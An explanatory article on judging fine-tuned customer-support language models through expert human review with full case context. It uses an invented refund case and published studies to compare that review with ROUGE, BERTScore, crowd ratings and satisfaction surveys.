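# Human expert review of fine-tuned language models: judging customer-support replies in context

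## What expert review in context is

Expert review in context is a way to check whether a language model's replies to customers are good enough to send. People who know the support work read the model's replies and judge each one by the company's standard for that deployment. For context, they have the conversation, the customer's record, the policy in force and the documents the model received. The method suits any model that writes to customers, but it matters most for fine-tuned models because public tests do not cover one company's policies. A fine-tuned model is a general language model that a company has trained further on its own examples or preferences.

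An expert reviewer, in this sense, is someone who could have handled the case correctly without the model, by the standard of the particular business it serves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its test tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Such tasks reflect the standard of a profession, and a support reply can meet that standard in tone and structure while getting one shop's return window wrong. The research group Epoch AI came closer to a deployment standard when it graded models on its own staff's regular tasks, by the rules it applies to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an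 employee. Those six included the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index, so a high rank among models does not establish that a model is fit for a particular job.

### An invented refund case

The following case is invented. A shop gives customers 30 days to return a purchase, or 45 days if they are members, and its refunds take 5 to 10 working days. On day 34 a member asks to return a pair of headphones. The human agent who handled the case wrote: "As a member you have 45 days, so you can still return the headphones." This is the reference reply, the human answer that a model's reply can be compared with. Three replies from models are up for review:

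- Reply A: "As a member you have 30 days, so you cannot return the headphones."
- Reply B: "Yes, send them back. Your membership extends the window to 45 days."
- Reply C allows the return but promises the money within 24 hours.

Reply A is the closest to the reference reply in wording, but its decision is wrong, so any automated score based on resemblance could mislead. It is also clear and polite, so a reader without the policy has no reason to object to it. Reply B is correct but shares few words with what the human agent wrote. The mistake in Reply C is the hardest to catch. Its decision on the return is right, and a reviewer who checked only the membership record and the return window would pass it. The reviewer has to check the refund timetable to find the mistake, and the customer will not discover it until the next day.

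### What fine-tuning and retrieval change

A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a next word according to probabilities that depend on its weights, the numbers inside the model that fine-tuning changes. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers pair past customer messages with the replies that human agents sent, then adjust the weights to make each word of the recorded reply more probable, given the message and the words before it. The model learns the company's phrasing and its usual decisions, including old mistakes. Suppose the invented shop had only introduced the 45-day window for members last month. Nearly all its past replies to members on day 34 would be refusals, and a model trained on them would tend towards Reply A.

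Training examples can come from past replies or from a company's policies and workflows. In *LLM-Friendly Knowledge Representation for Customer Support*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewrote policies and workflows from the travel company Airbnb in a format organised by intent, context and action, and generated synthetic training examples with little human work. They ran this as an internal experiment and did not apply it to Airbnb's products.

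Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, another Airbnb team (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a method called ORPO, which combines ordinary supervised training on the preferred reply with a penalty that grows as the odds of the rejected reply rise relative to those of the preferred one. The model learns which replies people prefer, so whether it becomes more accurate depends on why people preferred those replies.

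Low-rank adapters (LoRA) make both kinds of training much cheaper. Much of a model consists of large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves such a grid, W, unchanged and trains two thin grids, U and V, so that the model computes with W + UV in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, U has 8 columns and V has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. The lower cost makes it practical to train new versions often. Zhao and colleagues used adapters in an automated pipeline that shortened their update cycle from three months to weeks. A review of last month's version may be a poor guide to this month's, so a company that frequently retrains its model also has to review it frequently.

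Retrieval does not change the model's weights. Before the model answers, a search system searches the company's documents and adds those it ranks highest to the model's input. A policy change can therefore take effect as soon as someone updates the document. However, the search can miss relevant documents and return irrelevant ones. Zhao and colleagues tested their system on a collection of ten thousand documents. After they trained the search and ranking models on human agents' feedback, 71% of the relevant documents appeared among the top 75 results, up from 63%. Of the eight highest-ranked documents, 41% were relevant, up from 36%.

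A wrong reply can therefore have several causes. In the invented case, the model that wrote Reply A may never have received the page on membership, or it may have received the page without it affecting the answer. The customer gets the same wrong refusal either way, but an engineer would fix the search in the first case and the training or instructions in the second. This is why the case context includes the documents the model received as well as the policy itself.

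*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support systems at the digital bank Nubank that run on general models, with fine-tuning left to future work. The systems use detailed instructions, step-by-step routines adapted from the manuals of human staff, and tools for looking up customer data. Nubank still needed people who knew the business to judge the results, so three operations analysts labelled real cases as pass or fail and wrote down a reason for each label.

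### Drafting for a human agent, or answering the customer

The standard for a reply depends on what happens to it next. In one arrangement, the model drafts replies and a human agent decides what to send. *Beyond "How may I help you?"*, a 2018 Airbnb paper, describes live-chat staff who spent much of their time typing or pasting the same messages, and proposes short suggested replies they could send with one click. In a newer system from Zhao and colleagues, a human agent sees two complete drafts, picks the better one, and records whether to adopt it and why.

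In the other arrangement, the model answers the customer directly. The Nubank systems do this but transfer the conversation to a person when a situation falls outside their routines, when they cannot retrieve the data they need, or when confidence in the proposed answer is low.

If Reply C is a draft for a human agent, it is mostly usable, since an attentive agent deletes the false promise about the money and sends the rest. A hurried agent may send it whole, so the human check reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If the model answers customers directly, the false promise reaches the customer every time. Reviewers can therefore judge drafts by how much correction they need, but when the model answers alone, they have to judge whether the reply could be sent unchanged and whether the model should have passed the case to a human agent instead.

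### Four practices that resemble it

Labelling preferences for training looks the most similar to expert review, because the same people may do both on the same screen. At Airbnb, 40 human agents annotated more than 5,000 support cases while serving customers, and their choices between drafts went into the next round of training. However, a preference only compares replies with each other. Someone offered only Replies A and C from the invented case would probably choose C, and that choice is useful for training even though neither reply is fit to send.

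Training on preferences can also make a model less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the clearer preferences alone, the model's helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap between the sources it cited and those people cited fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Restricting the data to replies that human agents had also adopted raised the overlap to 0.137 but lowered helpfulness to 0.718. The team also used an automated filter to discard 34.5% of the examples before training the model that writes replies. Such filtering is sensible for training data, but it would be a serious flaw in an evaluation because the remaining cases would no longer represent what customers ask.

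Crowd rating differs from expert review in who judges and what they can see. Crowd workers are recruited online, usually for small payments per task, and don't know the company. In their survey of the field, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) cite evidence that these workers tend to judge a text more by its form than its content. Raters of any kind have the same problem when they lack the relevant records. For *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026), three evaluators scored customer-service replies from 1 to 5 on four qualities: human likeness, continuity, tone and clarity, and task appropriateness. They saw a summary of the conversation, the customer's question and the reply. Evaluators can judge tone from these materials, but without the company's policy they could give Reply A high marks. All five small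 models in the study scored lowest on task appropriateness, the quality closest to doing the job, and averaging the four scores partly hid this. For example, one model averaged 4.1 overall but 3.7 for task appropriateness.

Customer satisfaction surveys record how the customer felt. Companies commonly ask whether the customer was satisfied with the help (CSAT), or ask right after the conversation how likely the customer is to recommend the company (transactional Net Promoter Score, or tNPS). These answers matter commercially, and no expert can supply them. But customers seldom know the policy, so they may give the lowest marks to a correct refusal. The member who receives Reply C may also give top marks before finding out that the money isn't coming. The scores also depend on which cases the model handles. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise its tNPS by sending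 hard cases and frustrated customers straight to human staff.

Expert review in context is closest in spirit to the scorecards used in contact centres. Long before language models, supervisors listened to a sample of calls and marked each employee on a checklist, typically covering the greeting, the identity check, courtesy and correct procedure. The marks are grouped by employee because they are used to coach or assess that person. Some of the items still apply to models, but others lose their point, since a model can produce a flawless greeting every time. The checklist may also miss how widely an error repeats, which matters more with a model. A new employee who misremembers the return window affects the customers on one shift, while a model with the same fault may repeat it in every similar conversation until someone notices.

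### Early criticism of human evaluation

Researchers have long had people judge generated text, but between 2019 and 2022 several groups found that their own field did it badly. In *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2019), van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues examined 89 conference papers from 2018. Only 55% gave the number of judges, and 12.5% of those with a human evaluation reported how far the judges agreed. The team also favoured large groups of readers over experts, citing evidence that expert opinion predicts ordinary readers' reactions only to a limited extent. Large groups are a good way to find out whether a text is easy to follow, but in the invented refund case, readers without the policy could not settle whether a member has 30 days or 45, however many of them there were.

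Researchers have also been inconsistent in naming the qualities they evaluate. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers from two decades, containing 478 separate evaluations. The papers used 204 names for 71 distinct qualities. Researchers did not define the quality in 279 of the evaluations, and in 311 they did not report the question that the judges had answered. Howcroft and colleagues had trouble working out what others had measured. When nine of them independently classified the qualities assessed in a set of papers, their agreement was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

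More precise review was possible, but it took longer and cost more. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a detailed protocol for marking factual errors that produced high agreement and caught kinds of error that automated metrics missed. Marking each 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. Support replies are usually much shorter, but reviewers also need time to look up the customer's record and the policy.

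Practitioners used "human evaluation" for almost anything that involved a person, including crowd work, user feedback, expert judgement and developers reading through samples themselves. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 61 more, mostly researchers, for *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*. In the survey, 89% said they always or often used some form of human evaluation, and 25% sought out expert judges. Of those who regularly read outputs by hand, only 38% regularly followed a formal method. One interviewee described reading a lot of samples and choosing the system that seemed better overall.

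Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, now sees more studies in which knowledgeable people mark specific problems in a text, partly because rating scales work less well on fluent output and crowd workers may hand the task to a chatbot. But human evaluation as a whole has become less common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share with any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period, while the share that used language models as judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. About 95% of the papers used automated metrics.

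## Automated scores based on similarity to past replies

A reference metric is an automated score of how closely a model's reply resembles a reference reply. A company with an archive of past conversations already has thousands of reference replies, so it can score a new model quickly and without paying anyone to read its replies. However, the calculation uses only the two texts, not the customer's record or the company's policy.

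### Counting shared words with ROUGE

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for evaluating summaries, is a family of metrics based on the words two texts have in common. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Suppose the model's reply has c words, the reference reply has r words, and they share m. A repeated word counts toward m only as many times as it appears in both replies. Precision is m/c, the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is m/r, the share of the reference's words that the model reproduced. The score usually reported, F1, combines precision and recall as 2m/(c + r) and ranges from 0 to 1.

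In the invented refund case, the reference reply has 14 words. Reply A, the wrongful refusal, has 13 words and shares all of them except "30" and "cannot", so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 22/27, or about 0.81. Reply B, which is correct, has 12 words and shares only "the", "45" and "days", so its F1 is 6/26, or about 0.23. "30" and "cannot" make Reply A wrong, but ROUGE-1 gives them no more weight than "the".

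Other versions take word order into account. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Neither helps Reply B:

| Invented refund case | Reply A (wrong) | Reply B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the reply | 13 | 12 |
| Words shared with the reference | 11 | 3 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.85 | 0.25 |
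| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

These figures compare whole words, without the optional step of reducing each word to its stem.

Length also affects the score, because every extra word in the reply makes c larger. Suppose Reply C repeats the human agent's sentence exactly and adds "Your money arrives within 24 hours." It scores 28/34, or about 0.82, slightly more than Reply A. If the added sentence correctly said "within 10 working days" instead, the score would fall to 0.80 because the reply would be one word longer.

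Differences in length can distort a whole ranking. *BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 language models on Arabic tasks such as question answering and summarisation. SILMA-9B, a fairly small model, ranked first on ROUGE-L and BLEU (an older word-overlap metric from machine translation), but 18th when three human judges rated a sample of the replies for correctness. Its answers were short, like many of the reference answers. Where the reference was the single word "Paris", other models wrote 25 words or more.

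Averaged across task types, the correlation between ROUGE and the human ratings was only 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The judges' ratings correlated with each other at 0.75. Arabic makes exact matching harder because the word for "the" attaches to the noun, but the length of the replies was a large part of the problem. When Al-Matham and colleagues used a language model to extract the bare answer from each reply before scoring it, the correlation for question answering rose from 0.34 to 0.81. For summarisation, extraction made the correlation worse.

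### Comparing meanings with BERTScore

BERTScore, published in 2020, gives credit for words that are similar without being identical. It uses a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers that depends on the word and the text around it. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

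The calculation then follows the same pattern as ROUGE:

1. For each word in the model's reply, find the most similar word in the reference. The average of these similarities is the precision, P.
2. For each word in the reference, find the most similar word in the model's reply. The average is the recall, R.
3. Combine them as F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Reply B should do better on BERTScore than on ROUGE, because "send" and "back" are close in meaning to "return". But Reply A also benefits, because "30" and "45" occupy the same position in almost identical sentences, so their vectors are likely to be similar, and most of the other words match exactly. BERTScore therefore penalizes a correct paraphrase less than ROUGE does, without reliably penalizing a wrong number.

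Raw BERTScores also fall within a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, twelve models scored between 0.875 and 0.914, although human evaluators rated some of them well above 4 out of 5 and others below 3. Researchers sometimes rescale the score by subtracting b, the typical score for two unrelated sentences, and dividing by 1 − b. This spreads the results out but leaves the ranking unchanged. If b is 0.83, for example, a raw score of 0.86 becomes about 0.18. A BERTScore is therefore of little use unless readers know whether it has been rescaled.

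### Why fine-tuning raises the score

Supervised fine-tuning makes the words of past replies more probable. If the reference replies come from the same archive, the training and the metric reward almost the same thing. A model can raise its score by learning how the company's agents greet customers, how long their messages usually are and which stock phrases they use, even if its decisions don't improve. A general model without this training is at a disadvantage because it may give the right answer in different words.

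Wrong decisions can even raise the score. If the invented shop introduced its 45-day window only last month, most of the test references for members on day 34 are refusals. Reply A could match one of them word for word and score a perfect 1. Reply B would share only "the" and "days" with that reference and score 0.16.

Reference metrics are therefore least trustworthy when a company is deciding whether to replace a general model with a fine-tuned one. Two studies have tested such comparisons against other evidence of quality.

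### Small fine-tuned models against GPT-4.1

The customer-service study mentioned above used a public collection of synthetic banking conversations. GPT-4o mini summarised the earlier part of each conversation, and GPT-4.1 rewrote the agents' answers, usually as two or three short spoken sentences that began by acknowledging the customer's situation. The researchers used the rewritten answers as both training examples and reference replies. They fine-tuned nine small models on 128,335 examples and tested them on another 36,669. They also tested three larger commercial models that had not been fine-tuned on this data.

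Six of the nine small models beat GPT-4.1 on ROUGE-L, even though GPT-4.1 had worded the references. The best, Qwen-3-4B, scored 0.396 against GPT-4.1's 0.304. GPT-4.1 had the agent's original answer and detailed style instructions when it worded the references, but in the test it worked from the same summary and customer question as the other models.

The three human evaluators rated 500 replies from each of eight models, without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings, out of 5, gave a different picture:

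| Model | Fine-tuned for the task | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.304 | 0.899 | 4.63 |
| Virtuoso-Large | No | 0.316 | 0.901 | 4.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | No | 0.277 | 0.894 | 4.19 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.384 | 0.912 | 4.15 |
| Qwen-3-4B | Yes | 0.396 | 0.914 | 4.07 |
| Phi-4-Mini | Yes | 0.375 | 0.911 | 4.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Yes | 0.239 | 0.883 | 2.71 |
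| Gemma-3-4B | Yes | 0.202 | 0.875 | 2.69 |

The metrics ranked the five fine-tuned models almost as the evaluators did. They separated the three good models from the two poor ones and differed from the evaluators only on the order of the top two, whose ratings were close. The metrics failed at comparing fine-tuned models with general ones. The three best fine-tuned models scored higher than all three commercial models on both metrics, but the evaluators ranked these fine-tuned models below all three commercial ones.

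GPT-4.1's lead over LLaMA-3.2-3B, the highest-rated fine-tuned model, was largest for task appropriateness, at 4.29 against 3.72. The lead was also larger in the middle of the conversation, where GPT-4.1 averaged 4.63 and LLaMA-3.2-3B 4.10, than at the end, where they averaged 4.76 and 4.62. Closing messages tend to be formulaic, so learning the usual wording may be enough for a model to write them well. The smaller gap is less certain because only 50 of the 500 replies from each model came from the end of a conversation.

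The study has several limits as evidence about real support work. The conversations were synthetic and came from one industry, and a language model had polished the references. The evaluators worked without the bank's policies, and the paper does not establish that they could have handled a bank customer's case correctly. Their ratings are therefore better evidence that the metrics misjudged general quality than that GPT-4.1 made the right decisions. The study also compared small fine-tuned models with larger general ones. It shows that a higher ROUGE-L score did not mean better replies, but it cannot show that fine-tuning made any model worse, because the evaluators did not rate the untuned versions of the small models.

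### One model before and after fine-tuning

Researchers need to compare the same model before and after fine-tuning to isolate its effect. Hosen (2025) did this in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, using Mistral-7B, an open model that he fine-tuned to advise students who want to study abroad. He trained it on 2,274 conversations, all generated by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model. Both versions then answered the same 50 new questions, and Hosen compared their answers with reference answers that also came from Gemini.

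The fine-tuned version scored higher on every reference metric, which on its own would suggest that the training had worked. ROUGE-L rose from 0.194 to 0.213, and the rescaled BERTScore rose from 0.098 to 0.161. The 95% confidence intervals for both increases excluded zero, so chance variation among the questions is unlikely to explain them.

Fact-checking, however, favoured the original model. An LLM judge had scored the two versions differently for accuracy on 18 questions, and the original scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the claims in the most sensitive cases against government, university and other official sources. On four questions, the fine-tuned version had confidently made a factual error that the original had not. For instance, it told international students in Australia that they would be eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after at least six months.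 Such students are generally not eligible and must hold separate health cover as a condition of their visa. The fine-tuned version also explained how to apply to Stanford for a medical degree that the university does not offer.

The original model declined or hedged on two of the 50 questions and the fine-tuned version on one, so refusals do not explain why the original won. The more likely cause was the training data, which contained the same kinds of error. One training answer said that international students might qualify for Medicare after twelve months. Hosen had an LLM judge examine 40 random training answers, with contested claims checked against outside sources. Eleven contained a clear factual error, or 16 by a looser count. The data had already passed automated quality checks, but those only covered things like format, duplicates and length.

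Four errors are too few to estimate how often the fine-tuned model goes wrong. The fact check covered selected answers instead of all 100, and no human raters took part, although Hosen had planned for two. Still, similarity to the references rose while the model began making false claims that official sources contradict. This result is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A support archive written by trained staff should contain fewer made-up claims than Gemini's answers did, but it may include outdated policies. Before a company uses past replies for training or as references, someone who knows the current policy should read a sample of them.

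### When the references are training examples

The usual precaution is to keep the test references out of the training data. In *SeenRef*, Jung and An (2026) measured what can happen without this precaution. They trained small adapters to imitate 294 individual contributors to the Korean Wikipedia, using up to eight comments by each. Each adapter then wrote a new comment from a list of points. An authorship verifier, a model that scores how likely two texts are to have the same author, compared the new comment with other comments by the imitated contributor.

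The choice of comparison text changed the result. When the verifier used a comment from the adapter's training set, the output scored 0.32 below the author's original comment, from which a language model had extracted the points. When it used the average over four comments that the adapter had not seen, the output scored 0.70 below. Using a training comment therefore inflated the output's relative score by 0.38 on the verifier's own scale. In an English version of the experiment, one verifier placed the imitation closer than the author's own writing to the author's training texts, but not to unseen texts.

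Copying does not fully explain the inflation. An adapter that almost never reproduced its training texts had about the same inflation as one that nearly always did. Training had apparently made the output more similar to those particular texts in ways that a search for copied passages would miss. However, Jung and An detected no inflation when they trained on 32 texts instead of eight. They also studied writing style and authorship verifiers, so their results do not show how much ROUGE would rise for a support model trained on thousands of replies.

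Support agents send many of the same prepared messages again and again, so if a company splits its archive at random, near-copies of the test references will probably remain in the training data. The company can remove them with a similarity search, or take its references from conversations after the last training example, which are also more likely to reflect current policy. Using several references per message also helps, because acceptable replies may be worded very differently. If Reply B were among the references in the invented case, a model that wrote something similar would no longer lose marks for it.

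### How companies use these metrics

Reference metrics remain common in industry research. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026), at the business communications company Dialpad, tested whether a support system needs a separate model for each task or can use one for all of them. They used thirteen open models and eight datasets, four drawn from Dialpad's customer calls, and trained more than 200 versions. Their main metric for the five writing tasks, such as summarising a conversation or answering a question, was ROUGE-1. For the three classification tasks they used exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference label exactly.

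Laskar and colleagues chose ROUGE-1 because it gives the same result every time and they wanted to compare training methods, not to establish how good the replies were. This is reasonable when all the models were trained on the same material, since none has a special advantage in wording. ROUGE-1 is less suitable for one of their tasks, in which the model must decide whether to answer, ask a follow-up question or call a software tool. The decision is what matters there, as in the refund case, but they acknowledge that ROUGE-1 measures overlap in wording.

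Their results also include the best evidence here that a higher score can reflect a real improvement. Fine-tuning one model, Qwen3-8B, for each of Dialpad's own writing tasks raised its average ROUGE-1 from 45.8 to 66.0 out of 100 and its average rating from an LLM judge from 3.51 to 4.38 out of 5. The tasks were summarising meetings and listing the follow-up work agreed in a call. Length and format are a large part of what the user asked for in such tasks, so learning to resemble the references may be much of what doing them well requires.

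In question answering, by contrast, the same model's ROUGE-1 score fell from 49.0 to 39.6 after full fine-tuning for the task. The training set had only 200 examples, all simulated, while experts had written the test answers in a different style. The drop fits the idea that the score follows the style of the training texts, but training on 200 simulated examples may also have made the answers worse.

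The retailer Home Depot used both automated and human measures to evaluate a new system for its contact centres before introducing it. In *RAG based Question-Answering for Contextual Response Prediction System*, Veturi, Vaichal and colleagues (2024) describe the system, a language model that retrieves company documents and suggests replies for human agents. They used 1,000 real chat transcripts to compare it with the existing system, which selected suggestions from stored answers. The new system's suggestions were about 20% more similar to what the agents had written. Human annotators preferred them 75% of the time and found them more accurate, more complete and more specific to the conversation.

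The two kinds of measure probably agreed because the new system had not been fine-tuned on the agents' replies. It had little chance to learn to imitate them, so a closer match was more likely to come from a better answer. The difference in quality was also large, which makes agreement more likely. The main text does not describe the annotators' experience, and the result concerns retrieval, so it is weak evidence that the measures would agree for a fine-tuned model.

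Veturi and colleagues also used AlignScore, an automated metric that checks whether a reply is consistent with a source document. In the refund case, comparing the replies with the policy page might at least catch the wrong return window in Reply A and the false promise in Reply C. The check would still need to use the right page and apply the member's terms to this customer.

### What the metrics are good for

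The strongest practical argument for reference metrics is that they can score far more replies than people can. In the banking study, the researchers automatically scored 36,669 replies from each of twelve models, or about 440,000 in all. The human evaluation covered 4,000 replies, and even that was too much work to include every model. The same replies and references also get the same automated scores each time, provided that nobody changes the software or its settings.

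This makes automated scores useful for catching regressions, which are tasks a model handled before an update but no longer does. When Laskar and colleagues trained all the weights of one model on four tasks in succession, its accuracy at identifying what customers wanted fell to 25.9%, compared with 99.5% for a model trained on that task alone. On Dialpad's own data, another model's ROUGE-1 score for listing follow-up tasks dropped from 61.3 to 46.1 after a similar sequence. No expert needs to read hundreds of replies to find failures of that size. A company that retrains every few weeks can run the same test after each update and investigate any sharp fall.

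A stable average is much weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Suppose an update to the invented shop's model replaced perfectly matching replies with Reply A for 2% of messages. Each of those replies would score about 0.19 points lower, so the average ROUGE-1 score would fall by less than 0.004. Most people would take such a small drop for noise, but the shop would be refusing all of those customers a return they were entitled to.

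Exact match is more dependable because it suits questions with a closed list of answers. In one of Dialpad's tasks, models had to assign each call one of 30 outcomes. Two versions of the same small model both gave a valid label about 96% of the time, but one chose the right label in 76.2% of cases and the other in 54.6%. The score measures whether the model chose the right outcome, as long as the reference labels are correct.

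A company can apply the same idea to parts of a written reply. In the refund case, it could record whether each reply allows the return, then compare that with the correct decision. Reply A would fail and Reply B would pass, the reverse of their order under ROUGE. Reply C would also pass, so the company would need a second check for the promised refund time. It can write such checks only for errors it already knows to look for.

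Simple metrics may also become more informative once researchers adjust them to human ratings. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) collected human ratings in ten languages for texts that models had rewritten in another author's style. They trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from each metric, then tested it on texts it had not seen. On their scale, 0 means no better than always guessing the average rating, and 1 means as close to the consensus as an individual rater. For style, the best single metrics were simple measures of overlap and similarity, which reached 0.43 and did better than the strongest LLM judges. All the metrics combined reached 0.78.

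Such metrics work better for style than for refund decisions, which depend on facts outside both texts. The method also requires human ratings first, and those ratings may not remain valid for long. In the banking study, GPT-4.1 had a ROUGE-L score of 0.304 and a human rating of 4.63, while the fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B had 0.396 and 4.07. A conversion from scores to ratings based on one of these models would give inaccurate ratings for the other, so a company that fine-tunes its model again would need new ratings to check whether its old conversion still works.

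## What reviewers need to see

Reviewers need the context of the case to judge whether a reply is right. This includes the earlier messages, the customer's record, the policy in force that day, the documents the model received and the actions it took. A reviewer who sees only the customer's message and the model's reply can't judge this much better than a reference metric can.

### What each part of the context reveals

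The table varies the invented refund case to show what a reviewer could miss if one part of the context were withheld.

| Withheld | What the reviewer could miss (invented examples) |
|---|---|
| Earlier messages | The customer has already said that she posted the headphones yesterday, so "send them back" in Reply B is no help to her. |
| Customer's record | The customer is not a member after all, so Reply B allows a return that is four days late. |
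| Policy in force that day | Reply A gives members 30 days instead of 45, and Reply C promises the money too soon. |
| Retrieved documents | The search never found the membership page, and Reply B was right only because the model had learned the rule in training. |
| Actions taken | Reply B tells the customer to return the headphones, but the model never registered the return, so the warehouse cannot match the parcel to her order. |

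Reviewers should see both the documents the model received and the full policy. If the search missed the membership page, Reply A might look like a sensible reading of the retrieved documents, but the shop would still have wrongly refused a member. Reviewers therefore have to judge the reply against the full policy. The retrieved documents help them trace errors and spot lucky answers like the one in the table, which will become errors the next time the policy changes.

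The model's actions are the easiest part to forget because the wording of a reply doesn't reveal them. When Nubank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, Gupta and colleagues found that the new version answered without first looking up the customer's data until they added an explicit instruction to do so. A reply written without the lookup may read just as well as one based on it. Nubank logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every call the model makes to another system, so a reviewer with that log can check whether a card described as reissued is really on its way.

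### Experiments on what raters see

Most experiments on context have varied how much of the conversation raters can read. *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) used 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowd workers saw one of the recommender's messages with none, three or seven of the messages before it. Some judged whether the recommendation was relevant to the request. Others also saw the film seeker's next message and rated how useful the recommender's message was on a three-point scale. Three workers judged each message under each condition.

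In other versions, the workers saw no earlier messages but received either the seeker's first request for a film or a GPT-4 summary of the conversation. The table gives the workers' agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What workers saw before the message | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
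| Seven messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The first request only | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A GPT-4 summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Workers who saw no earlier messages gave more positive ratings, probably because they had no evidence against the recommendation. Missing context makes verdicts noisier, but the main danger for a support review is that it also tends to make the model look better than it is.

On usefulness, the majority verdict of workers who saw no earlier messages matched that of workers who saw seven in only 15% of cases, fewer than if one group had picked among the three answers at random. Yet workers within each group agreed with each other moderately well. Raters who lack the same information can agree on a wrong answer, so high agreement does not prove that they saw enough.

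Workers agreed less about usefulness when they saw the longest history, because it sometimes conflicted with the seeker's reaction. For example, the recommender might repeat a film that the seeker had already mentioned, and the seeker might then promise to watch it. Workers with less context could not notice the conflict, so their higher agreement is no reason to hide the history.

The result for the first request may not carry over to customer support, though reading one message takes far less time than reading seven. People in these conversations usually stated their taste early and kept to it. In support, the deciding fact may come late, as when a customer mentions in her fourth message that she is a member. Siro and colleagues also caution that the label these workers agreed on may not always have been the most accurate one. The study had no ratings from the film seekers to check it against.

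Background about the person asking matters too. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), language models invented plausible details for vague questions, such as whether someone who asks if coffee is healthy has high blood pressure. Human raters compared answers from three pairs of models, with and without these details, and gave 2,700 ratings in all. The details raised agreement between raters by about 3 to 9 percentage points, but only the largest increase was statistically significant. Raters who saw the details also mentioned style and other surface qualities less often when they explained their choices. Part of the effect may come from the procedure, because these raters first had to check each answer against the details one by one.

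Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can change which model wins. Without context, human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40% (percentages are of questions with a clear majority verdict). When both the models and the raters had context, the raters preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33%. When only the raters had it and the answers stayed the same, Gemini kept its lead, and the winner didn't change in the other two pairs either. A company that compares two models should therefore give both of them the records they would have in service. If it gives the records only to its reviewers, it may pick the model that is better at answering without them.

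### One reply, a whole conversation or a handover

Reviewers also need to know which part of the conversation to judge. Usually this should be a single reply, clearly marked on the screen and shown with everything that came before it. Without the mark, reviewers may judge different replies. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), two annotators rated empathy in 200 dialogues. Their average kappa was 0.76 for dialogues with a single exchange and 0.64 for longer ones. The paper attributes the difference to the annotators' different views of which turn to judge.

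Judging one reply at a time makes errors easier to trace, but it distorts the error count when a model repeats itself. Suppose the customer in the invented case objects to Reply A three times and the model refuses her three more times. Reviewers would count four errors by reply but only one by conversation, because one customer was wrongly refused. The count by reply helps an engineer who wants to know how the model responds to objections, but the count by conversation is closer to what the shop needs to decide whether to use the model.

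Some faults appear only across a whole conversation. A model may ask for the order number three times or contradict an earlier promise, even though each message is acceptable on its own. Reviewers can judge whole conversations about as consistently as single replies, depending on the question. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), 109 crowd workers rated 467 conversations with recommendation systems and the 2,235 system replies in them. On a scale similar to kappa, their agreement on single replies was 0.61 for relevance and 0.38 for how interesting the reply was. On whole conversations, it was 0.57 for overall impression, 0.48 for whether the system completed the task and 0.29 for efficiency.

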